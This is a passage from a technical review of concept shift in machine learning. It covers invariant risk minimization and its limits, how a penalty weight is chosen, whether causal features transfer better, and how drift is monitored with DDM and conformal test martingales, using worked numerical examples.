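| Hidden common cause | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRMv1 was better in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On new data from the training environments, it was worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

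They also used a real association, between gender and profession in short biographies. They selected the training data so that the person's gender was the typical one for the profession in 99% of cases in one environment and 80% in the other. They reversed the association in the test data. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 78.8%, though for attorneys and paralegals it reached only 47.1%.

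The gain nearly vanished when the shortcut had meaning of its own. On film reviews with the names of well-known actors inserted, a moderate penalty (λ = 10) raised accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. With λ = 100, the classifier handled misleading names better, but its overall accuracy fell to 70.4%.

These results have two weaknesses. The researchers chose λ for the main experiments by measuring accuracy on the shifted data, which nobody has in advance. Their tuning results also conflict with the table above. For shortcuts from a hidden common cause, ERM was more accurate than IRM on shifted data at every λ tested, in all 12 combinations of data set and label noise, but the accompanying text describes IRM as consistently better.

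Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) got a much less favourable result in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*. They used clinical notes and online posts from different sources. In the training data, the label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and in the test data the ratio was reversed. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and repeated the best one five times. The table shows accuracy under the reversed ratio for the group of cases where each method did worst.

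| Method | Drug abuse in notes | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| Downsampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

Downsampling discards training examples until the label is equally common in both sources, so the source no longer helps predict the label. This simple step beat every invariance method tested. IRM's lead over ERM was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

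The two studies differ partly in which criterion is appropriate. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the label frequencies equal across environments. In the other study the frequencies differ, and Tan and colleagues derive separation as the right goal, whereas IRM aims at sufficiency. But an adversarial method designed for separation averaged only 56%, so using the right criterion would not have been enough. The classifiers also differ in flexibility. A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly in every environment, which makes the risks and their gradients too small for a penalty to have much effect.

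### Choosing the penalty weight without test data

All these methods have a setting such as λ that decides how much accuracy in training to give up for stability. The usual way to choose a setting is to compare accuracy on held-out data, but that favours exactly the models that the penalty should prevent. The coloured digits show this for four ways of choosing between the colour and the digit:

| Accuracy used for the choice | Colour | Digit |
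|---|---|---|
| New pictures from both training environments | 85% | 75% |
| Second environment, after training on the first | 80% | 75% |
| Worst group by label and colour | 0% | 75% |
| Test environment | 10% | 75% |

Holding out a whole environment still selects a model that relies on colour, even though it seems closer to the real task. With only two training environments, it also leaves just one for training, so the penalty cannot be computed.

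Selecting the model with the highest worst-group accuracy gives the right choice, the digit classifier. It is right 75% of the time in every group, while the colour classifier gets every green picture with label 0 wrong. But this method requires someone to suspect that a classifier might rely on colour and to record the colour of each picture. Tan and colleagues could use it because they knew the source of every validation example.

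A team with labelled test data could also use it to settle the choice, but would then no longer depend on the training environments alone. Better selection does not always make a method work. Tan and colleagues found no point during ERM's training at which it did well under the reversed ratio.

### Training without environment labels

IRM and V-REx need to know which environment each example comes from. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, needs only the order in which somebody collected the data. The idea is to learn features in which a detector of distribution shift finds no change over time. For concept shift, the detector works as follows:

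1. Go through the encoded examples in order, and measure how far each one lies from its nearest neighbour with the same label.
2. Rank this distance among those of the earlier examples with that label. Without a shift, every rank is equally likely.
3. Let an imaginary gambler bet against equally likely ranks. Without a shift, the probability that the gambler's capital ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is at most 5%.

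Training then minimizes the usual loss plus λ times a smoothed version of the gambler's average capital.

Because the detector compares only examples with the same label, it tests whether P(Z|Y) stays the same, which is separation rather than sufficiency. Majumdar calls this "anti-causal" concept shift and leaves general changes in P(Y|X) to future work. The distinction doesn't matter for the original coloured digits, but when digit frequency differs between environments, this method should favour the wrong feature, as separation does.

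On coloured digits, the method performed about as well as IRM without knowing when the shift occurred. The task was easier than the original, because the colour matched the label in 90% of the first half of the training data and 60% of the second, compared with 90% and 80% in the original. In a second experiment, a shortcut weakened gradually during training and reversed at test. Such data has no separate environments, so IRM does not directly apply, but the method came close to the best possible accuracy of 75%.

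The method can still fail if the training data never vary in the way that matters at test time, or if the detector is too weak to pick up a change that remains in the features. The first problem affects every method in this section and is discussed in the next.

### Do causal features transfer better?

Much of this work assumes that a model based on the causes of the label will transfer better to new environments. In 2024, Nastl and Hardt tested this assumption in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* on 16 tabular prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, models with all features were more accurate than models with only causal features, both in the original environments and in new ones. Training methods designed for invariance did no better than ordinary ones on the same causal features.

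One reply is that the set of causal features was incomplete. The theory behind ICP guarantees a stable relation only for the full set of direct causes, and survey data rarely contain all of them. The results of Reddy and colleagues described earlier support this explanation, since most of their gain came from adding plausible causes. This defends the theory but does not help someone who has only the recorded variables.

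Another reply is that causal models protect against extreme changes, which such data may not contain. In the regression problem, ERM has a mean squared error of 0.9 in a new environment with σ² = 5, compared with 5 for the causal predictor X₁. If the relation between Y and X₂ also changes sign, ERM's error rises to 37, while X₁'s stays at 5. Nastl and Hardt's results suggest that such reversals are uncommon between the populations they studied. Their results are much weaker evidence about spam filters, where people deliberately try to break the relation the model has learned.

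## Does stability across training environments carry over to the test distribution?

Stability carries over only if the training environments differ in the ways that will matter at test time. This condition fails if the environments are too alike, if they differ but are too few for the number of spurious features, or if something that stayed fixed in all of them changes at test time.

### Cows and camels

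In a set of training photographs, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so a classifier trained to tell them apart learns the background and then fails on a cow at the beach. (*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) traces the example to a 2018 paper by Beery and colleagues.) Federici and colleagues work through an extreme version, in which the photographs come from several locations and, in all of them, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand.

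In these data the background determines the label, so the location has no uncertainty left to remove:

I_train(Y;E|background) ≤ H_train(Y|background) = 0

The sufficiency penalty for the background is therefore zero, whatever the value of λ. The separation penalty is zero too, because the label also determines the background. The independence penalty is the same for the background as for the animal, so it can't favour the animal.

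Statistical tests don't help either. In a spreadsheet with one column for the animal's features ("horns" or "humps") and one for the background ("grass" or "sand"), the two columns would be identical apart from the words used, so anything we compute from one would come out the same for the other. We need outside knowledge to determine that horns, rather than grass, make an animal a cow.

Suppose 30% of the cows in the test pictures stand on sand and 30% of the camels stand on grass. A classifier that uses only the background then drops from 100% accuracy in training to 70% at test. If there are equal numbers of cows and camels, and of training and test pictures, the latent concept shift is 0.117 nats.

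Suppose instead that 2% of the animals in one of two equally large training locations stand on the "wrong" background. These exceptions make the background's relation to the label differ between the locations, and about 800 labelled pictures are enough to detect the difference with 80% power. A significant result requires at least six exceptions, all from the same location. The exceptions also help ordinary training, because the animal and the background no longer predict the label equally well; the animal now predicts it better. Another million pictures without exceptions would neither reveal a difference between the locations nor make the animal the better predictor.

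### More shortcuts than environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many environments IRM needs. In their model, the label is +1 or −1, and each feature is the label times a number, plus noise. That number is the same in every environment for stable features but depends on the environment for spurious ones. The input is a function of all these features that preserves the information in them, and the training data are unlimited.

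Let k be the number of spurious features and m the number of training environments. If the function and the encoder are both linear, there is a sharp threshold:

- If m > k, every encoder that satisfies IRM's constraint and has a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features, barring unlikely coincidences.
- If m ≤ k and the environments are linearly independent, some encoder satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features, and has a lower risk than the best predictor based on the stable features alone. IRM minimizes risk under its constraint, so its optimal solution relies on spurious features.

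The count matters because an encoder can add spurious features together. Let p be the weights in such a sum, μₑ the strengths of the spurious features in environment e, and σₑ² the variance of their noise. The sum looks stable if its best coefficient is the same everywhere, which requires

p·μₑ = c × σₑ² for every training environment, with the same c

This gives one equation per environment for the k weights. A solution exists when there are no more equations than weights, and each new environment leaves less freedom in choosing the weights.

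Take two shortcuts with a noise variance of 1:

| Environment | Strength of first shortcut | Strength of second shortcut | Strength of sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Training 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Test | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Each shortcut is visibly unstable on its own, but their sum has the same joint distribution with the label in both training environments. The sum therefore satisfies sufficiency, separation and independence exactly, and its risk has no variance for V-REx to penalize. A stable feature of strength 1 gives 84% accuracy everywhere on its own, while the sum alone gives 98% in training. This is an instance of a further result by Rosenfeld and colleagues, that a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and outperform the invariant predictor. With equally common labels, the best predictor based on both the stable feature and the sum gets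 99% in training and 7% at test. A third training environment with strengths 1 and 1 would show that the sum is unstable, and no other combination of the two shortcuts would be stable across all three.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that two environments often sufficed in its experiments, although its linear theorem requires far more. Rosenfeld and colleagues summarise that requirement as roughly d − r + d/r environments to reduce d inputs to r features, or about 850 for 784 pixels and 10 features. Their own threshold is much lower, requiring only one more environment than there are spurious features. The coloured digits just meet it, with two environments and one spurious feature. Five hospitals would cover at most four spurious features, and nobody knows how many a collection of tissue images contains. The threshold also assumes that training solves IRM's constrained problem, and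 Kamath and colleagues showed that the practical version may not solve it.

### Non-linear encoders

With a non-linear encoder, counting no longer helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor that looks invariant in training:

1. Draw a ball around the typical spurious features of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its cases.
2. Inside the balls, use only the stable features.
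3. Outside them, use every feature, as ERM would.

With 1,000 spurious features and balls about 22% wider than the typical distance from the centre, fewer than one training case in 30 trillion falls outside the balls, so IRM's penalty is practically zero. But if the test environment is far enough from all the training environments, nearly all its cases fall outside them, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious relations are also strongly reversed in the test environment, the error rate can exceed 97%.

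The diagnostics from earlier sections also can't detect this problem unless the sample includes one of those rare cases.

This existence proof doesn't show that training would find such a patchwork. I would guess that a network trained in small steps usually doesn't find one, but that would be due to how the network learns, not to the penalty. The theorem is also compatible with the large gains Grunenwald and colleagues got from IRMv1, because they trained linear classifiers on text with one kind of planted shortcut at a time.

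### A change that no training environment contains

Sometimes several explanations fit the training data but lead to different predictions in the test environment. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) study this problem in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, using a linear model in which hidden factors influence both X and Y.

Here is a small case of their model. In training, X has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and Y rises by 1 on average for each unit of X. Perhaps X causes Y. Or X has no effect, and a hidden factor raises both. The distribution of X is the same in all training environments, so both explanations fit equally well. At test, the average of X lies 3 units higher or lower. If X causes Y, then Y moves with it, and otherwise Y stays where it was. The mean squared error depends on the coefficient that the model gives X:

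| Coefficient | If X causes Y | If a hidden factor raises both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 1.9 | 9.1 |

No coefficient guarantees an error below 3.5, so the limit comes from the data rather than the algorithm. One training environment with a shifted X would settle the question.

Kostin and colleagues generalize this compromise and prove that existing robust methods do worse than it when the training data leave such gaps. On gene expression data, those methods fell further behind as the share of test data from unseen environments grew. The compromise requires a bound on the size of the test shift, and under the model's assumptions, no changes act directly on the label or on the hidden factors.

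### When no invariant representation exists

Reddy and colleagues consider what happens if the hidden factors do change. In one of their simulations, an unrecorded variable U affects both X and Y:

X = 0.3U + noise
Y = X − 2U + noise

U averages −2 in one training environment and 2 in the other. If U varies little within each environment, then Y ≈ X + 4 in the first and Y ≈ X − 4 in the second. Y rises with X within each environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downward, which is called Simpson's paradox. In an experiment of this kind, IRM, V-REx and group DRO (which minimizes the highest risk among the training environments) also learned a downward slope.

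Invariance methods fail here because X has no invariant representation. A representation that keeps X fails sufficiency, because the same X goes with values of Y that are 8 apart. One that discards X also fails, because the average of Y is 3.4 in one environment and −3.4 in the other. The relation between X and Y for a given U is the same in both environments, but the data don't include U.

One remedy is to give the model the average of X in each environment, written a, as a second input. Since U averages a/0.3, the relation becomes Y ≈ X − 6.7a, which also holds in a test environment where U averages 4. The method requires a batch of unlabelled inputs from that environment, and it extrapolates a straight line beyond the training data.

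The other remedy is to add recorded variables that carry information about U. As described earlier, such variables lower I(Y;E|Z). Under Reddy and colleagues' assumptions, they also raise both I(E;Z) and I(E;Z|Y), so independence and separation would penalize the features that help. In slides on the paper, Reddy and colleagues nevertheless describe such variables as a way of approximating invariance.

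Another of their theorems is less convincing. It states that under hidden confounding a model needs only features that are informative within each environment, because the terms for the various shifts cancel. The proof uses two inequalities, but the identity that links sufficiency, separation and independence implies that they can hold together only as equalities. The theorem therefore covers only the special case where I(Y;E|Z) equals I(Y;E).

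Their experiments on real data look bad for invariance. These are average accuracies over five tabular data sets, after tuning on data from the original environments:

| Method | Original environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 83.7% | 80.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.5% | 79.6% |
| IRM | 67.7% | 65.5% |

But on three of the five data sets, IRM's accuracy was identical to two decimals for every random seed, as if it always made the same prediction. On a fourth, its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points between seeds. The results in the table probably reflect how hard IRM is to train more than the value of invariant features.

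Nastl and Hardt provide better evidence for keeping non-causal features, because they also compared sets of features under ordinary training. The models with all features were more accurate than the causal models and lost no more accuracy in new environments. Algorithms that search for causal features automatically either failed to run or chose features that did no better.

The argument for invariance is still that it protects against extreme changes. In the example with two shortcuts, the predictor that uses their sum beats the stable feature until the sum has lost about 70% of its strength. After that the stable feature does better, and its lead is 77 points after a reversal.

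### Missing environment labels

Many data sets don't record where each example came from. Some methods then infer environments from the data, often by splitting the examples by whether an ordinary model gets them right.

This works very well on the coloured digits. ERM predicts from the colour, so the colour matches the label in every example of one group and in none of the other. The digit matches the label in 75% of the examples in each group. An invariance method applied to these two groups would immediately stop using the colour.

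Now suppose that the digit matched the label in 90% of pictures and the colour matched it in 80%. ERM would mostly follow the digit. Splitting the pictures by whether the digit rule classified them correctly would make the digit look completely unstable, while the colour would match the label in 80% of both groups. The procedure would then discard the stable feature and keep the shortcut. It works only if whatever an ordinary model relies on most is spurious, which the pooled data cannot confirm.

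Majumdar's method needs the relevant changes to show up in the order in which the data were collected. Reddy and colleagues discuss a method by Prashant and colleagues that trains a separate expert for each value of the hidden variable, so every value in the test data must also have occurred in training. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (2026) argues that boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, implicitly identifies suitable environments. This might explain why XGBoost does so well on tabular data, although a good result on new environments doesn't show that it succeeded by finding the right groups.

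None of this helps with the cows and camels example, because if no picture breaks the pattern, no way of splitting the pictures will reveal it.

### Checks before deployment

The simplest check is to count how often each possible shortcut feature occurs with each label in every environment. If a combination such as "cow on sand" never occurs in an environment, the data from that environment can't separate the feature from the label. If the combination is missing from every environment, someone has to collect examples of it. Finding every combination is reassuring only about the features that someone thought to check.

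The standard check is to hold out one environment at a time, train on the others and measure accuracy on the one left out. For the examples above, with two training environments, training on the first gives:

| Model | First environment | Held-out second environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour classifier | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Background classifier (cows and camels) | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Stable feature and two shortcuts | 99% | 98% | 5% |
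| Digit classifier | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ranking by held-out accuracy again favours the models that rely on shortcuts. The change between the first two columns is more informative because it identifies the colour classifier as one of these models, but the other two show almost no change.

Passing a stability test shows that a model copes with the kinds of difference that exist between the recorded environments. The strength of this evidence about a new environment depends on how many were recorded. Suppose a finished model does well in five fresh environments, drawn at random from the same population as the deployment environment. At 95% confidence, the model could still fail in up to 45% of that population. With twenty environments this bound falls to 14%, and it takes 59 to get below 5%. These figures don't apply if the deployment environment isn't a random draw from that population, for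 instance because it lies in the future. It then makes sense to hold out the most recent year, or whichever environment best reflects the change that is of concern.

One can also check whether the held-out environment is able to expose a shortcut. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024) reports that when a benchmark reverses the spurious relation, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data are not strongly and positively correlated. The check is therefore to train a few dozen varied models and plot their accuracy on the held-out environment against their accuracy on familiar data. If the two rise together, as they do for colour and digit between the training environments, the held-out environment probably doesn't reverse any shortcut that these models use. A good score there is then only weak evidence that the models would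 still perform well under a reversal.

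## How is concept shift monitored as new data arrive?

Tests before deployment cover only changes already recorded, so a model in use needs further checks as new labels arrive. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a hospital tests its new labels every week at a 5% false-alarm rate. If nothing changes and the weekly tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%.

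Dividing the 5% among the 52 tests keeps the yearly false-alarm rate at 5%, but each test then needs much stronger evidence to signal a shift. If the tests use overlapping windows of data, this correction is also too strict, because consecutive results are nearly the same. Cobb and Van Looveren found that bounds that ignore the overlap can overstate the false-alarm rate by orders of magnitude. A detector whose threshold is set using such a bound misses changes it could have caught.

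Sequential tests are designed to allow for repeated looks at the data. If the data change after example c and the alarm comes at example a, the detection delay is a − c. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) distinguishes two ways of limiting false alarms. One limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the stream. The other sets a minimum for the average run length, which is the average number of examples until a false alarm. The weekly test has an average run length of 20 weeks and will eventually raise a false alarm.

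### Watching the error rate

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, tracks a classifier's errors. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) gives its update rule. After i labelled examples, let p be the share of errors so far, and

s = √(p(1−p)/i)

DDM records the values p_min and s_min from the point where the error rate was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3 s_min. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) describes a version that starts storing new data at the warning level and replaces the model at the drift level.

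Suppose the colour classifier has seen 1,000 pictures from the training distribution and got 150 wrong, and that this is its lowest error rate so far. Then p_min is 0.15 and s_min is 0.0113, so the warning level is 0.173 and the drift level is 0.184. Now the colours reverse, and the classifier gets 90% of new pictures wrong. After 15 more pictures, p is about 0.161 and s is 0.0115, so p + s reaches the warning level. DDM reports drift about 31 pictures after the reversal.

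If the reversal comes after 10,000 pictures, the delay is about 96 pictures, because the new errors have to raise an average over a much longer history. ADWIN, another popular detector, avoids this by splitting its window of recent data into an older and a newer part, comparing their averages, and dropping old data when the difference is too large. Another problem with DDM is that its threshold of three standard deviations applies to a single comparison. DDM makes one after every example, so the threshold doesn't limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

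A higher error rate does not by itself show concept shift. In the imagined test set, P(Y|X) is the same as in training, but the colour classifier's error rate rises from 15% to 26%, and DDM would report drift after about 270 pictures. DDM can also miss concept shift. In the actual test set, P(Y|X) changes greatly, but the digit classifier's error rate stays at 25%, so DDM would not report drift.

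*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's error rate may rise because a hospital starts to treat much older patients than those in the training data, or because a new strain is especially dangerous to children. Only the new strain changes the risk for a given patient.

### Betting that the data have changed

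Conformal test martingales control the probability of ever raising a false alarm without assuming a particular distribution. They use the same idea as the imaginary gambler in Majumdar's training method. As Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, explains, the procedure repeats four steps for each new labelled example:

1. Compute a score for how unusual the example is, such as the size of the model's error.
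2. Turn the score into a p-value, the share of examples so far with a higher score, breaking ties at random.
3. Multiply the gambler's capital, which starts at 1, by 1 + ε(p − ½). The gambler chooses ε between −1 and 1 before seeing p.
4. Raise an alarm if the capital reaches 1/α.

If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average of p is then ½, so the capital stays the same on average whatever ε is, which makes it a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so an alarm threshold of 100 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%.

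For the colour classifier, let the score be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With 15% errors so far, a wrong answer gets a random p-value between 0 and 0.15, and a right answer gets one between 0.15 and 1. A gambler who expects more errors sets ε to −1. The capital is then multiplied by 1.425 on average after an error and by 0.925 after a right answer, and the game is fair because

0.15 × 1.425 + 0.85 × 0.925 = 1

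Once 90% of the answers are wrong, the capital typically grows by about 36% per picture. Starting from 1, it reaches 100 after about 15 pictures.

But the gambler's capital has usually fallen below 1 by the time the change comes. The average stays at 1 only because of a few very lucky runs, while in a typical run this bet loses about 4% per picture. After 1,000 pictures without a change, the capital is around 10⁻²⁰, and the alarm then comes about 175 pictures after the change instead of 15. The Simple Jumper, a common strategy, slows the losses by spreading the capital over five values of ε, including 0, and continually moving some of it between them.

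Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that with a fixed bet the delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. They start a new gambler at every example, give each a small share of the initial capital, and add up the capital of all the gamblers. A gambler who starts just after the change has no losses to recover. With the shares from their simulation, the delay of 175 pictures falls to about 50. In the simulation itself, restarting cut the delay by a factor of up to about 350 compared with a fixed bet, which is a weak baseline.

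They also prove that, with a learned score and better bets, the delay approaches

log(c) / D(new distribution ‖ old distribution)

for late changes, and that no method can do better in the setting they study. For the coloured digits the divergence is 1.40 nats, so a change after 1,000 pictures would take about five more to detect. That figure leaves out the cost of learning the score and of a stricter α, so real delays would be longer.

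### Finding out what changed

A betting martingale grows whenever the scores change, whatever the reason. *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) splits the evidence between two martingales. One is computed by comparing each example only with earlier examples that have the same label, and the other is based on bets on the labels. If their random tie-breaking is independent, their product is also a martingale.

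On 9,298 scanned digits from the US Postal Service, the gambler who compared digits with the same label reached a capital of about 10¹⁰, so some digits had started to look different. However, Vovk uses "concept shift" to mean a change in P(X|Y). This gambler would win nothing in the influenza example, because P(Y|X) changes there but P(X|Y) does not.

WATCH, a method by Prinster and colleagues, is designed to detect changes in P(Y|X). It runs a second martingale, on the inputs alone, alongside the main one. When the inputs change, WATCH estimates how much more common each kind of input has become and weights the earlier examples accordingly when it computes p-values. The main martingale should therefore not raise an alarm under a mild covariate shift. WATCH diagnoses concept shift if only the main martingale raises an alarm, and a covariate shift too extreme to correct if both do.

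That rule fails when P(X) and P(Y|X) change together. For the coloured digits, an input martingale computed on the full image would detect the new mix of colours and digits, and WATCH would wrongly attribute the reversed relation between colour and label to covariate shift.

Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly the method detects concept shift. The table compares its average delay, in number of examples, with that of an earlier method that tracks how often the model's prediction intervals miss the true value.

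| Data | WATCH, 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Earlier method, same limit | WATCH, average run length of 20,000 | Earlier method, same run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH is three to five times as fast under the stricter kind of control, but the advantage mostly disappears if occasional false alarms are acceptable.

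### Changes that the score cannot show

A martingale uses only the p-values, so it misses any change that leaves them evenly spread between 0 and 1. Hallberg Szabadváry demonstrated this in *Conformal Blindness* (January 2026) with two normally distributed variables, X and Y, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The score is the probability density of Y given X under the original distribution. When the means of X and Y move from (0, 0) to (20, 10), the new points don't overlap with the old ones, yet the martingale never grows.

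It is easy to misread this as a missed concept shift. Before the change, the average of Y for a given x is 0.5x. Afterwards it is

10 + 0.5(x − 20) = 0.5x

The spread around this average is also the same, so P(Y|X) has not changed and the example is pure covariate shift. The martingale is therefore correct to raise no alarm if the goal is to detect only concept shift. In the note's other example, the averages move to (2, 2). The average of Y for a given x becomes 1 + 0.5x, which is concept shift, and the capital grows beyond 10²⁵⁵.

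A later extension, Hallberg Szabadváry's *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026), splits any shift into a visible and an invisible part. For a fixed score,

D(old ‖ new) = D(old scores ‖ new scores) + average over the old scores of D(old cases with that score ‖ new cases with that score)

A shift affects the p-values only if it changes the distribution of the scores. For the coloured digits, the total shift is 1.55 nats. All of it is detectable if the score records whether the colour classifier is wrong, but none of it is if the score records whether the digit classifier is wrong, because the digit classifier's error rate is 25% both before and after the shift.

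The extension also constructs an invisible shift that does change P(Y|X). The correlation is now 0.8, and the score depends only on the distance between Y and its predicted value. The shift leaves the distribution of these distances unchanged, but in one of the examples Y is now almost always below the prediction instead of half the time. The old model's mean squared error stays at 0.36, and its prediction intervals still contain Y at the nominal rate, but a refitted model could reduce the error to about 0.13. Using the signed error as the score would reveal the change at once.

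An attacker who knows the score could exploit the blind spot. Hallberg Szabadváry trained a classifier on handwritten digits and used its confidence as the score. He then replaced each digit in the stream with a handwritten letter that received almost the same confidence. The martingale behaved as it had for digits, but it quickly detected letters chosen without regard to the score.

The ratio of new to old probability has no blind spot as a score, but it requires knowing the shift in advance. More practically, Hallberg Szabadváry suggests either combining several scores into one, which may still miss some changes, or running a separate martingale for each score. With k martingales, each should raise an alarm only when its capital reaches k/α. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below α but makes subtle changes harder to detect.

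### Betting on predicted labels

Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, try to get more out of a few labels by adding many unlabelled inputs. At each step, their method works as follows:

1. Fit a small model to the new labelled examples.
2. Use it to predict labels for the new unlabelled inputs, and compute a score K₀ that rises with the number of positive predictions.
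3. Simulate M data sets in which the old relation still holds, and treat them in the same way to get K₁ to K_M.
4. Multiply the capital by (M+1) K₀ / (K₀ + K₁ + … + K_M).

If nothing has changed, the real data set is one more draw like the simulated ones, so the factor averages 1. If K₀ is twice as large as each of 128 simulated scores, the capital nearly doubles. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor. As a test of concept shift, however, the method assumes that P(X) is fixed, because a change in P(X) could also trigger an alarm.

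In their concept-shift simulations, Tenzer and colleagues used binary X and Y, with 15 labelled and 135 unlabelled examples at each step, and ran 500 repetitions of up to 500 steps. Their method had more power than two likelihood-ratio tests and a test based on prediction-powered inference, which also combines labels with predictions. Adding their method to a combination of those tests also raised power, most of all when X and Y were weakly correlated.

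Unlabelled inputs contain no information about P(Y|X) when P(X) is fixed and known, so all the evidence comes from the 15 labels, and the method probably did better than the others because it placed better bets. Its power is also proven only for changes that make the positive label more likely for some inputs and less likely for none. The proof therefore does not cover the coloured digits, where label 1 becomes more common among red pictures and less common among green ones, and the number of positive predictions stays the same on average.

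### Scarce and late labels

If a team labels one picture in a hundred, a detector that needs 15 labels raises an alarm only after 1,500 pictures have arrived. Any delay in getting the labels postpones the alarm further.

Late labels can also be misleading if some outcomes become known sooner than others. Suppose 10% of one-year loans default, with defaults spread evenly over the year, and a loan counts as repaid only at the end. After six months, every known outcome is a default. A monitor that uses only the labels that have arrived would calculate a default rate of 100%. It should instead compare loans of the same age, for example the share of this year's loans and of last year's that defaulted within six months.

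Monitoring of any kind is still rare for medical AI. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for it. The paper proposes testing whether the data have changed, then whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, and finally looking for the patients most affected.

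One paper looks for concept shift by first testing for a change in label frequencies and, if it finds none, testing the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The paper acknowledges that this works only if P(X) is stable, because a joint test also reacts to covariate shift.

When labels are scarce, Dolin and colleagues suggest substitutes such as billing codes, or readmission within 30 days instead of within 90 days. The relation between the substitute and the true outcome can change, for instance when a hospital revises its billing rules, so some true labels are still needed to check it.

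They also suggest labelling the cases the model is least certain about, but when only a few cases can be labelled, others can be more informative. For a model that uses both colour and digit, the uncertain pictures are red high digits and green low digits. Labelling one of these provides 0.88 nats of evidence for the reversal on average, compared with 1.10 for a randomly chosen picture and 1.62 for one the model is confident about. Errors are rare where the model is confident, so each one is stronger evidence of a shift.

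Telling the shifts apart is still difficult with a very large data set. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. The table had no real outcomes, so they constructed labels from product similarities, then changed the labelling rule partway through without changing the inputs. Their best detector was an MMD test on inputs and labels together, approximated to run fast enough on data of this size.

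When the change flipped between 5% and 10% of all labels, this test flagged 80.4% of the affected parts of the stream and 3.2% of the unaffected parts. When the change flipped less than 0.6% of labels, the test detected nothing. Pullu and colleagues ran each scenario only once, and they used some of the same data to set the threshold and to calculate the false-alarm rate.

The new rule also made positive labels more common. If applied everywhere, it would label 45% of rows positive, compared with 22% under the old rule. A joint test doesn't show how much of its signal comes from label frequencies alone. Even in the weak scenarios, the share of positives rose by about 0.6 percentage points where the change was fully active. With the study's 100,000 reference rows, that is more than four standard errors, so counting positive labels might have detected the change that the MMD test missed, provided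 the stream was otherwise stable.

### Labels that depend on the model's decisions

Many systems receive labels for only some of their decisions. The lender sees defaults only among the applicants it accepted, and few people check the emails that a spam filter has deleted. Complaints will reveal a shift if spammers' new wording resembles what the filter already lets through, but the filter's recorded error rate may not change if legitimate senders start to write in a way that it blocks.

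Taking a small random sample of the hidden cases solves this problem. For example, a lender could approve 2% of the applicants its model would reject. Because they are chosen at random, their default rate at each input is an unbiased estimate of the rate for all rejected applicants with that input. Each of them represents 50 rejected applicants in an estimate of the overall error rate, so a few unusual cases can change that estimate a lot.

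Monitoring is harder when a decision changes the outcome. Suppose 60% of the patients flagged by a sepsis model would develop sepsis without treatment, and early treatment prevents half of these cases. After deployment, only 30% of flagged patients develop it. The model appears to raise more false alarms, and a martingale on its errors would grow. P(Y|X) has changed for the recorded labels, but the patients' risk without treatment has not.

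A hospital can't distinguish this effect from the disease becoming milder using recorded outcomes alone, however it analyzes them. It would also need to record who received treatment and why, or withhold the alert from a random group, which would often be unethical. It can instead compare patients whose treatment was delayed for unrelated reasons, such as a busy ward, with patients treated promptly, but then it has to assume that the two groups were otherwise similar.

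## What can be done once concept shift is found?

The right repair depends on why the relation between inputs and labels changed.

| Cause | Repair | What the repair needs |
|---|---|---|
| A variable that nobody recorded affects the label | Record it, or something correlated with it | Values of the variable for old cases too |
| Label frequencies changed | Multiply the model's probabilities by a correction | A stable P(Z\|Y) and the new frequencies |
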